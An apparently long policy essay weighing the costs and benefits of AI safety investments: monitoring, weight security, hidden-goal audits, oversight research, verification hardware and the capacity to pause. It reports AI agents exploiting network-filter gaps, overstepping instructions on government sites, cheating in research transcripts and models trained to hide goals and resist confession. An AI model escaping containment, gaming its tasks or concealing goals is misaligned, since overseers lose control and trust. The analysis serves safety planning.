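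The assumption that the runner-up bears no costs before it adopts AI fits the third future especially badly, because accidents there spread to everyone. This also weakens the incentive to invest. A firm whose agents damage other companies may not pay for the harm, and a careful firm may be harmed by a careless one whatever it does. Jackson recognises this "weakest-link problem" and suggests that businesses or governments coordinate.

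The paper makes a good case for safeguards in the severe-accident scenario, a modest one in the ordinary-harm scenario and none in the loss-of-control scenario, which it deliberately sets aside. It suggests limiting how fast agents can act, giving them few permissions, installing kill switches and keeping a way to run essential services without AI. Most of these measures are inexpensive. Many firms have room to improve. In a 2026 Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, only one in five said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

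### Protecting models and software

Anyone who copies a model's weights (its learned parameters) can run the model without the developer's monitors or halt system, and can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Developers already have a commercial reason to protect weights, which are expensive to produce and valuable to rivals. In the severe-accident scenario, the same protection keeps powerful models from criminals. It could matter even more in the loss-of-control scenario, because it also makes it harder for a model to copy itself to computers where nobody can switch it off.

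Stronger security can be costly. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI isolated its riskier research from the internet and from other internal systems, and it says meeting the new standards "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Those measures mainly contain agents, but many would also help prevent theft. Basic protection of weights probably passes the no-regrets test for any company that keeps its models private, though it has no use where developers publish the weights. Protection against a determined foreign intelligence service costs far more, and much of its value comes from the two worse scenarios.

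Both hackers and misbehaving AI agents can exploit flaws in ordinary software. Testing can reveal only the flaws that the tested inputs trigger. A machine-checked proof can rule out a whole class of errors for every input within stated limits. Few programs have such proofs because writing them by hand is so laborious, but AI models that write proofs can reduce the work.

This approach reduces defenders' need to trust their own AI tools. A separate program checks each proof, so a model with hidden goals couldn't easily pass off a false one. It could still prove something irrelevant, so people have to read what each proof establishes. A program with no memory errors may still have other weaknesses, such as a badly designed password check.

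### Sorting the safeguards

The classifications below are judgements about the net benefit to society, since none of the sources measures these safeguards in all three scenarios.

| Investment | Ordinary harm | Severe accident | Loss of control | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-proof records | Positive | Positive | Positive if investigators can still act | Probably no-regrets |
| Monitoring agents with access to money, private data or live systems | Probably positive | Large | Large until systems learn to hide | Probably no-regrets |
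| Monitoring all frontier research | Probably negative | Positive | Large until systems learn to hide | Low-regrets if the overhead stays modest |
| Central halt system | Around zero | Large | Large if the system is still contained | Low-regrets |
| Incident reporting | Positive | Large | Positive if warnings arrive in time | Probably no-regrets |
| Basic weight security | Positive | Large | Positive | Probably no-regrets |
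| Weight security against foreign intelligence services | Probably negative | Positive | Potentially very large | Low-regrets or conditional, depending on cost |
| Machine-checked proofs for widely used software | Positive if AI keeps the cost down | Large | Positive but limited | Probably no-regrets |

The two monitoring entries use the same technology and differ only in how much of a company's work it covers. A 20% overhead is a substantial loss for a company that spends billions on computing, so full monitoring would move towards the conditional class if the cost didn't fall. OpenAI could partly settle the question by publishing how much computing it monitors and how many serious cases the monitors catch.

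Incident reporting has a net benefit for society in every scenario, but it can leave the reporting company worse off in all of them. Companies already have reasons to monitor agents that could empty the company's accounts, so a legal duty would probably change how they report incidents more than how they monitor agents.

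## Investments that pay mainly if the risk is severe

Companies get some everyday benefit from records, monitoring and security, even if AI never causes anything worse than ordinary harm. They get much less from four other investments: research on concealed goals, methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, technology for verifying international agreements, and the capacity to pause. Someone who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe would fund little of this for its ordinary uses, but those uses still reduce what a funder loses if the danger never comes.

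### Looking for concealed goals

Methods for finding concealed goals are hard to test because nobody has a collection of models known to have developed such goals in ordinary training. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built their own. They trained versions of a language model, each version to show one of 14 behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, opposition to AI regulation, or flattery. Some versions learned the behaviour from conversations that displayed it, and others from invented documents that described it. The team then trained every version not to confess, using either a milder or a tougher method, which produced 56 models.

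An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its secret. The team counted a run as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. This tool used another model to write many text fragments for the tested model to continue outside the usual chat format, which sometimes revealed what the tested model hid in conversation. The success rate was above 80% for models that had learned from documents, but the tool gave hardly any advantage against models that had learned from conversations and gone through the tougher training.

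A developer looking for an accidental goal wouldn't know how it had arisen, so they wouldn't know which of these success rates to expect. If the search found nothing, the model might have no such goal, or the goal might be hard to find.

Some of this work has everyday uses. The investigator easily found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to bond emotionally with users, which a company might want to remove from a product. In the severe-accident scenario, the same tools could detect a model that an attacker had sabotaged by poisoning its training data. Research on models that deliberately deceive skilled examiners has few uses outside the loss-of-control scenario.

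### Supervising systems more capable than their supervisors

Behaviour training depends on someone recognising a good answer, so researchers are looking for ways to train and check models whose work people can't judge directly. In weak-to-strong supervision, a weaker model teaches a stronger one, as a stand-in for people teaching a superhuman system. In iterated amplification, developers split a hard question into easier ones and combine the answers. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge.

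Debate has some experimental support. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When the adviser was a person instead of a model, many of the judges' errors came from the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. But *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) argues that it is too early to rank such methods for agents doing real work, because hardly anyone has tested debate on a large scale.

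Supervision also gets harder as the gap in ability grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) measures the gap with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should take about ten of every eleven points. With a 400-point gap between the AI systems, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about deception), 10.0% in a test of finding backdoors in code, and 9.4% in a war game. The rates fell further when the supervised system was stronger.

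Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to improve weak-to-strong supervision. Let W be the weak teacher's score, S the strong model's score after learning from it, and C the best score the strong model could reach with correct answers to learn from. The share of the gap recovered is:

(S − W) / (C − W)

The improvements that the Institute for Progress reported for this project, 23% by two people and 97% by Claude, are shares of the gap recovered. Nine copies of Claude did the work, at a cost of about $18,000. Claude's best method recovered 94% of the gap on new mathematics tasks and 47% on new coding tasks, but it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's normal training system. Anthropic had tried only one idea at that scale, so the failure doesn't show that the approach is hopeless,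 but success on small models is weak evidence about large ones.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports a later experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on improving the safety of an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a set of safety tests, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus. Sonnet's solution used just over 2,000 training examples, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure.

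If that saving holds up, companies would want it whether or not catastrophic risk is real. They would also want better answers, and *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that strong models reason better when they revise their work after criticism from a weaker model. Supervision research therefore has more everyday value than its purpose suggests, as long as it concerns failures that tests can detect. That value does not extend to research on systems whose mistakes nobody can recognise.

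### Interpretability

Interpretability means reading a model's internal workings instead of relying on what it writes. Some of it already saves money. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) studies how to detect users asking Google's model for help with cyberattacks. Having a second language model check every request can double the cost of running the first. A probe costs less because it is a much smaller program that looks for a pattern in the numbers the first model has already calculated.

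The best probes were about as accurate as a language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A combined system, in which a language model handled the 8% of cases where the probe's result was least certain, made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margin of error was wide. Google now uses probes in Gemini, but attackers who adapt their requests still often get past them, and earlier designs failed on long prompts.

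A more ambitious aim is to translate everything a model computes into concepts people can understand. The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, each ideally standing for one idea. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared these tools with versions that had important parts fixed at random values. The real tools should have scored much higher if they were finding meaningful structure, but they did not.

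| Test | Real tool | Partly random version |
|---|---|---|
| How easily people can interpret the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well single features reveal a known property | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How well editing features changes the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests can't establish whether sparse autoencoders have found anything meaningful. They might have, but they were also little help to Sheshadri's investigator.

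Probes for known kinds of misuse probably pay off for companies that run large models whether or not catastrophic risk is real, while research on reading unknown goals still pays off mainly if the risk is severe. Google can train a probe on thousands of hacking requests because it knows what they look like. Nobody has a confirmed example of a model secretly planning to escape human control, so a probe for that would have to learn from artificial cases.

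### Verifying international agreements

Governments that want to limit dangerous AI development may hold back because they expect their rivals to cheat. To trust an agreement, they need to know that data centres are being used as their owners claim and that nobody is hiding others. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, describe six largely independent ways to check:

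- security features inside AI chips, which could log what the chips do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence gathering

The methods that rely on people could start soonest, but how well they work depends on how many insiders are willing to lie. Cheaters could probably get around the technical methods until there has been much more research. The Institute for Progress reports that, even by optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on them.

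The institute wants the US government and industry to set up a consortium to fund this research. Its members would share test hardware, and an ideal cluster of chips for building prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. They would also run a contest in which teams agree on mock limits for their own small clusters, then win prizes for breaking them undetected or for catching another team that does. They would then build a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could verify.

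The consortium could test several methods. Power meters can help distinguish training a model from running one, although an operator might disguise the difference. Inspectors could audit a data centre by rerunning a random sample of its work. An AI inspector could examine confidential files, report only whether the owner had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

The technology would have commercial uses even without an agreement or pause. The institute's *Faster AI diffusion through hardware-based verification* compares it to the odometer, which let used-car sellers prove how far their cars had travelled. An AI developer could prove that a model had passed a safety test without handing the model over, and customers could check that they were getting the model they had paid for. The essay proposes a tamper-proof enclosure containing an AI chip and a second processor that checks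 how the chip is used. It estimates that developing the design to the point where industry could take over would cost about $30 million over three years. The hardware would also help protect model weights from theft.

Baker and colleagues add that if governments could see how buyers used chips, they could replace some blanket export bans with narrower rules, which would increase chip sales. These benefits are plausible, but no one has measured them. The institute's essay says that companies are unlikely to develop the technology themselves because none has the right mix of skills and incentives. A sceptic could reply that customers don't value the technology enough to pay for it.

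The technology might also fail when it matters most. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that verification able to withstand highly capable AI adversaries may be very difficult to build. Verification would therefore be most useful for reaching an agreement before such systems exist. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) think that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take further research, testing and talks with the authorities.

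### The capacity to pause

A government or company can prepare to pause AI development without deciding to do it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the US government could prepare if it ran a single project to build AI that matched people in every mental skill. Managers would decide in advance what level of risk should stop work. Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause, and nobody could begin the next stage without making a positive case that it was safe. Staff would have to report worrying capabilities well before those capabilities reached the level that required a pause.

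Speed matters here. Hastings-Woodhouse points to a system the United States set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence. In its first year, the system cut the time for a critical warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

A single company can already pause. OpenAI head Sam Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Getting several companies to stop together is much harder when each suspects the others will carry on.

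Preparing for a pause mostly involves planning, reporting and rehearsal, so it should cost far less than pausing. It also has some everyday value, because a company that has practised stopping a system can withdraw a faulty product faster.

### Paying for insurance

A homeowner might pay $1,000 a year for fire insurance that pays out $700 a year on average. The homeowner expects to lose $300 a year, but the purchase is still sensible because an uninsured fire would be ruinous. Insurance can therefore be worth buying without a positive return in every scenario, or even on average.

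The earlier example of research on concealed goals follows the same pattern, losing 8 in the ordinary-harm scenario and gaining 490 in the loss-of-control scenario. If the probability of loss of control is 1%, the research loses about 3 on average. A funder who cares only about averages would not fund it, but one who especially fears the worst outcome might.

Comparing alignment research to fire insurance makes the research look more dependable than it is. A fire policy reliably pays what it promises, and insurers set its price using records of many fires. Research on concealed goals has to prevent the disaster instead of compensating for it, and it may fail, so funders don't know how much protection they are paying for.

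### Paying to keep a choice open

Option value is a different reason to spend early. The OECD explains that delaying an irreversible commitment has extra value when the outcome is uncertain and people may learn more. In an overview, Zhao distinguishes this from insurance because the value comes from new information, so it doesn't depend on how much the decision maker dislikes risk.

Suppose a government can spend 10 now on the technology and plans for a targeted slowdown. There is a 10% chance that the danger is severe, and the government learns whether it is in the next period. Slowing down gains 300 if the danger is severe and loses 100 if it isn't. The table subtracts the 10 wherever the government makes this investment.

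| Plan | Danger is severe (10%) | Danger isn't severe (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never build it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build it now and slow down regardless | 290 | −110 | −70 |
| Build it now and slow down only if the danger is severe | 290 | −10 | 20 |
| Build it only after learning that the danger is severe | 290 | 0 | 29 |

Building the ability to slow AI development later is worthwhile whenever the probability of severe danger is above 3.3%, though slowing down regardless of the evidence is a bad bet. The best plan is to wait for a warning before building this ability, provided the government has at least a 70% chance of finishing in time. Otherwise, it would do better to build now. The case for early spending therefore depends on how long the technology takes to develop relative to how much warning people will get. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a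 post on thezvi, that without groundwork, coordination will come too late or have to use much worse methods.

The example also assumes perfect evidence. If tests catch only 60% of severe dangers and raise a false alarm in 10% of safe cases, the average value of building the capacity to pause falls from 20 to −1. If they catch 80% and raise a false alarm in 5% of safe cases, it is 9.5. If a system could hide its danger from every test, the government would never slow down when it needed to, and the average would be −19. Better research on concealed goals would therefore make the capacity to pause more valuable.

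Excessive caution can have irreversible effects too. *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* weighs the risk of lasting environmental damage against the risk of irreversibly spending money on climate policies that prove too strict. In most of the cases it covers, the environmental risk matters more, and the option value of early precaution is about half its opportunity cost. AI policy has the same conflict, since people who die while a slowdown delays a cure can't benefit from it later. But there is no comparable model for judging which risk is larger.

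Keeping options open doesn't require slowing AI development. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare for hostile uses of AI, without restricting the pace of progress.

### Conditional pacing

The Institute for Progress's proposal for "pacing" automated AI research is close to the third plan in the table. The institute wants the government to work out in advance which activities would pose severe risks and to set thresholds for them. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to serving customers, developing new applications, making models safer or strengthening society's defences.

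The institute gives some possible thresholds as illustrations:

- models improve by more than a set amount in a given time
- an AI system finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption
- an AI system helps someone make an effective biological weapon below a certain cost
- misaligned systems cause more than a set amount of harm over a given period

People who expect AI to stall can accept such a plan without giving up much, because they don't expect anyone to cross the thresholds. In August 2026, evidence on whether AI was speeding up its own development was mixed. Anthropic's tests suggested that its latest models were improving faster than the earlier trend, but independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no acceleration.

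The plan for moving resources has two problems. If companies crossed a threshold for misaligned behaviour, using more computing power to serve the same models could spread the fault. Wider use is a better response to research that is moving too fast than to models that can't be trusted. The move would also be hard to check, and the institute concedes that it may be impossible, even in principle, to verify that a company is using reinforcement learning only to improve alignment.

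Verification technology matters because crude limits are easier to enforce than precise ones. If governments signed a deal today, they would probably have to enforce it through large-scale inspections or by shutting down whole data centres. The institute warns that without better technology, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing" AI development. Better verification might let a government restrict one dangerous kind of research while hospitals and businesses keep using AI.

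### Speculative targets, missing feedback and misuse

Sceptics object that this work aims at systems that don't exist. Improve the News' *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development* summarises their view that the case for a pause rests on "stacked premises". If a catastrophe requires four things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance given the ones before, its probability is about 6%, which is still above the 3.3% at which the capability in the example becomes worth building. If each step has only a 20% chance, the probability is 0.16%, and the capability isn't worth building on these figures. The objection is therefore about the size of the probability, which the number of steps alone doesn't settle.

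The lack of feedback is a more serious problem. A city learns from each flood whether its defences work, but if no loss of control occurs, researchers may not be able to tell whether a programme prevented it or was useless. They create substitutes for this feedback, such as models with planted secrets and weak models teaching strong ones. In Anthropic's trial on Claude Sonnet 4, the method failed a harder test, which shows both that people can learn from such substitutes and how misleading early results can be.

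Automated research needs especially careful checking. When Anthropic reviewed about 1,600 transcripts from its later experiment, it found attempts to cheat in 39. A funder can insist on tests that the research team hasn't seen, but even these won't include a system more capable than any that exists.

Sceptics also say that defending against misuse requires hands-on experience, which a pause would interrupt. This is a reasonable argument against stopping all development, but a weaker one against preparing to stop or a plan that moves researchers into safety work.

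These tools could be misused in every scenario. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. A chip that can prove its location and activity could also be set to run only with a licence, which would give whoever issues the licences a great deal of control. They suggest limiting verification to very large clusters and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Some verification devices could also give hackers or AI systems new ways to break in, so the institute would keep its verifiable data centre separate from its most secure one. Research on concealed goals carries a smaller risk of misuse, because the training that produced Sheshadri's test models could help someone build a model with hidden loyalties.

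These safeguards against misuse would have to last as long as the hardware. If a government later removed them, verification could do substantial harm even if AI were not dangerous, so it would no longer be a low-regrets investment.

### When to call it insurance

An investment can accurately be called "low-regrets" if the funder would lose little in the ordinary-harm scenario and an identifiable person or company would use the results anyway. If nearly all its value depends on severe danger, "insurance" is the plainer word, even if the investment costs little. The table applies this distinction, but its entries are judgements because no study has measured the returns in all three scenarios.

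| Work | What remains if no severe danger appears | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Probes for known misuse | Much cheaper monitoring | Probably no-regrets |
| General tests for hidden behaviour | Fewer product faults; detection of sabotage | Low-regrets |
| Supervision methods for work that tests can check | Better answers and cheaper training | Low-regrets |
| Plans and thresholds for pacing | Faster withdrawal of faulty products; better-informed officials | Low-regrets |
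| Verification hardware | Trustworthy claims about models; protection of weights; possibly more exports | Low-regrets if customers want it and safeguards hold; otherwise insurance |
| Detecting deliberate deception by highly capable systems | Scientific knowledge | Insurance |
| Reading unknown goals inside a model | Scientific knowledge; perhaps better debugging | Insurance |
| Supervising systems whose mistakes nobody can recognise | Little | Insurance |

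Whether such an investment is cheap insurance can depend on the funder's budget. A $30 million verification programme would be a minor expense for the US government but could use up a small foundation's entire budget. If no agreement followed and no customer wanted the hardware, the foundation would have paid a lot for insurance it never used.

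## What alignment investments displace

For a large government or AI company, money is often the easiest resource to replace. Alignment work also takes skilled researchers, computing power, time, managers' attention and political goodwill, and using these for one safeguard leaves less for others. Supporters of a "no-regrets" measure can easily overlook what it displaces, because a product delay, for example, isn't billed as an expense.

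### Time and computing power

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the clearest examples of lost time. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Staff used the time to attack and strengthen their own research systems and extend monitoring. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the two weeks ended, and many jobs involving its new Astra models had to wait until staff could move them to more secure systems.

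OpenAI says the second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered both training and evaluation of its most capable models. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, says the pause was caused by an agent that found a gap in the network's filters during a search task and used it to reach a public chatbot. Monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI decided to abandon that training run and start a new one, so it probably also wasted some of the computing power already used.

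Customers could still use ChatGPT during the September pause, and a company can put idle chips to other uses. In August, OpenAI moved its safety and alignment jobs to the new systems first. The main effect of the pauses was therefore delay, and the company didn't estimate what that delay cost. In its August post, it estimated the overhead of monitoring but not the cost of the lost research time or the engineers' work.

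The two pauses add up to about 25 days, a tenth of the eight-month lead over China that the Institute for Progress attributes to the United States. The United States lost less of its lead than that, because some of OpenAI's research continued and its American rivals kept working. OpenAI may have worried more about those rivals, since a company loses more by pausing if its rivals don't. In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By late September, 北京商报 had reported that Anthropic had also paused non-essential training.

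Products can also come out late. On 28 September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had become more persistent at completing tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because the company had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI gave up some sales but may have avoided damage to its customers and its reputation, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay was a net loss.

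### Staff, attention and political goodwill

After its own incidents, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams, 北京商报 reports. Anthropic would have paid their salaries anyway, so the move displaced whatever they would have built. The newspaper doesn't mention how many people already worked on those teams, so the figure shows a change in priorities but not the total effort.

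Senior managers' time is even harder to increase. On Friday 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had overstepped their instructions on government websites, and hours later it announced the training pause. It delayed Astra the following Monday. The next day, chief executive Sam Altman was due to open the company's developer conference in San Francisco while its president, Greg Brockman, attended a White House meeting. Safeguards that need frequent decisions from the same few people use time that doesn't appear in their budgets, while tamper-proof records require almost no such decisions.

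Asking a government for one policy uses up political capital that could help win another. President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Campaigners who spent the next two years asking his administration for a compulsory pause might get nothing and have less influence left to win incident reporting rules, which are supported both by people who believe catastrophic risk is real and by those who don't.

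Companies also have to choose what to ask lawmakers for. OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory safety rules based on what models can do. It also backs four California bills on independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, protection for young people, and AI-assisted biological threats. These all compete for lawmakers' time, and protecting young people has little to do with loss of control.

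### What would have happened anyway

Additionality is the part of an investment's effect that would not have happened without it. If V is the net benefit of some work and q is the share of it that others would have done anyway, then:

added value = (1 − q) × V

Suppose a foundation gives an AI company $1 million to reduce false statements by its chatbot. The company had planned to spend $900,000 on this itself and now doesn't need to. The grant pays for $100,000 of extra work and frees $900,000, which the company might spend on advertising or a bigger model.

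A stronger commercial case for an investment weakens the case for outside funding. This is a problem for the no-regrets approach, because the work that is most clearly beneficial in the ordinary-harm scenario is often work that companies will fund to please their customers. Adaptation planners in Ethiopia had a similar problem when they found that most of their promising options were already in the ministry's plans.

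Outside money can still improve on what companies would do for commercial reasons. If a company would have fixed a fault in two years and a grant gets it fixed now, the public gains two years of better service. A donor can also pay for work that the company has little reason to do, such as making its chatbot less flattering, publishing its methods or testing rivals' models.

### Why worthwhile safety work goes undone

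Hallegatte, Lecocq and de Perthuis first explain when public action is unnecessary. Someone who installs an air conditioner gets the benefit and should normally pay for it. Some services, such as seasonal forecasts, benefit a group of subscribers who can share the cost. Governments should act only if the benefits to society exceed the cost, and the case is strongest where people would otherwise protect themselves too little. The climate examples below come from their paper, and the last column applies their reasoning to AI.

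| Why people do too little | Climate example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| They lack information | Local effects of climate change | Tests and failure records that other developers could use |
| They have to act together | Irrigation networks and shared rivers | Limits on training that work only if rivals accept them |
| They don't look far enough ahead | Ski resorts that will run out of snow | Ways to supervise systems that don't exist yet |
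| Other people bear the harm | Irrigation that takes water from power producers | Agents that break into other organisations' computers |
| They follow outdated standards | Civil engineers who only meet the building code | Developers who train for benchmarks that reward guessing |
| They can't afford it | Poor communities and countries | Volunteers who maintain widely used software |

Competition makes several of these problems worse. A company may know that a safeguard would pay for itself within two years and still leave it out because a rival could take its customers within six months. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman write that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, but also propose shared safety standards. If every leading company has to spend two weeks on the same check, none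 falls behind the others.

Such a rule would cost the government little, although companies would have to pay to comply. Hallegatte, Lecocq and de Perthuis likewise note that some effective public adaptation measures cost almost nothing. But they warn that public help can encourage people to take more risks, which economists call moral hazard. If a government pays for research on monitoring, a company might cut its own monitoring budget or release riskier models.

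A donor should therefore ask why the company wouldn't pay for the work itself. One good reason would be that the harm the work prevents would fall on outsiders. Another would be that rivals could copy a useful result for free. If nobody can name a reason, the grant will probably just replace the company's own money.

### When safety work speeds up AI

Safety work can make AI more useful, which attracts customers and investment and may speed up AI development. This effect, called capability spillover, is mostly a benefit in the ordinary-harm scenario, but in the loss-of-control scenario it leaves people less time to prepare.

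Suppose a programme cuts the probability of losing control by 0.5 percentage points but makes dangerous systems arrive two months sooner. If each lost month of preparation would have cut the probability by 0.2 points, the programme reduces the risk by 0.1 points overall. If the systems arrived three months sooner, the programme would increase the risk by 0.1 points.

People have argued about this for years in the case of preference training (RLHF), which Paul Christiano helped invent. In a January 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defended the early work, arguing that researchers could hardly make progress on harder alignment problems before trying the basic solutions. Christiano also argued that RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at that point because simpler methods worked almost as well, and that companies would have developed it anyway as it became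 more valuable. Avoiding it, in Christiano's view, would have led people to underestimate what models could do, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later.

The claim about revenue looks weak given the 2022 experiment by Ouyang and colleagues, in which contractors preferred a small model trained with RLHF to one more than 100 times its size. The claim that companies would soon have developed RLHF anyway is more convincing, but if it is true, safety researchers did little to make everyday chatbots better behaved, just as they did little to speed up AI. The best remaining argument for their work is that it gave them an earlier start on the harder problems.

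In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated whether popular safety tests measure anything different from general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it to give each model a capability score. They compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety test. The correlation can range from 100%, when the two rankings are identical, to −100%, when one is the reverse of the other.

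For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues counted anything under 40% as low.

| Safety test | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
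| GPQA | Hard science questions used in oversight experiments | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Resisting the urge to agree with the user | −66.8% |

A company that does well on the first four could simply have built a more capable model. Ren and colleagues call presenting such gains as safety progress "safetywashing". The results also help in judging additionality, because a score that rises whenever models get bigger will probably rise without a grant. Flattery got worse as these models became more capable, so there was no reason to expect ordinary progress to fix it.

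The choice of measure can also change the result. Researchers often want to know whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of this, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it also rewards correct answers. A measure based only on the mismatch between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 20.1%. A funder who wants models to admit ignorance should pay for progress on the second measure.

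The study can't show that safety research speeds up AI. A high correlation may only mean that capable models also do well on the safety test. A high correlation for GPQA also doesn't prove that an oversight method tested on its questions is really capability research. Ren and colleagues reply that the tests then in use gave no way to distinguish safety research from capability research.

The models they studied date from 2024 or earlier, and the pattern for flattery may not have lasted, since Claude Sonnet 5 flattered users less than its predecessor. More recent work gives clearer evidence of spillover. For example, the Qwen Team's training against cheating made coding agents better behaved and more useful.

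### How much society should spend

Jones approaches the question from the other end and calculates how much of its GDP a country should spend on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. The model assumes that AI will be built either way and has five main inputs:

- the risk of extinction if nobody spends anything, which is 1% in the baseline case
- the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, which is half
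- the effectiveness of spending, defined as the share of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would eliminate, which is also half
- the time until the danger arrives, which is ten years
- the value of a life, which is $10 million, or about 180 years of an average American's consumption

The last figure falls to about 120 years by the time the danger arrives, because people will be ten years older and the model gives less weight to the future. Jones's approximate formula is then:

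share of GDP ≈ risk × removable share × value of life − 1 / (effectiveness × years)

With the baseline inputs, the approximation gives 0.01 × 0.5 × 120 − 1 / (0.5 × 10) = 0.60 − 0.20, or 40% of GDP a year. The first term is what people would pay to eliminate the removable risk, and the second adjusts for the limited effectiveness of the spending. The approximation is inaccurate for amounts this large because each extra dollar removes less risk than the last and is more painful to give up. The full equation gives 15.8%, which over ten years would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

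| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero. According to the approximation, a country should spend nothing if:

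effectiveness × years × willingness to pay < 1

In the baseline case, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.60 = 3. It falls below 1 if the risk is only 0.1% or the spending is a fifth as effective. In the full equation, with the other inputs unchanged, spending is worthwhile if the risk exceeds about 0.24%.

Many sceptics about catastrophe could therefore accept a large budget if they accepted Jones's estimate of effectiveness, but that estimate is a guess. Jones argues that the amounts are less strange than they look, because Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, but concedes that there is little sense that this was the right amount.

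Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They think arguments based on the distant future go too far for a democratic government, because those arguments would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

In practice, it would be hard to find enough to buy with one per cent of US GDP, which is roughly $290 billion a year, or about $850 per person. Very few people work on verifying AI agreements, for example, and if a government suddenly offered them billions, their salaries would rise long before many more people joined the field. Jones's figures also include whatever companies already spend.

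### The cost of delaying AI's benefits

Jones's spending model leaves out the benefits people lose if AI is slowed down. In an earlier paper (2024), Jones asked how great a risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth of 10% a year. Jones found that if AI also reduces mortality, relatively large risks can be worth taking, because for someone alive today, dying because a cure came too late is as bad as dying in a catastrophe.

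*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, an online post about that paper, adds the option of pausing the release of advanced AI to work on safety. It also allows the economy to grow without AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk because people still get richer while they wait.

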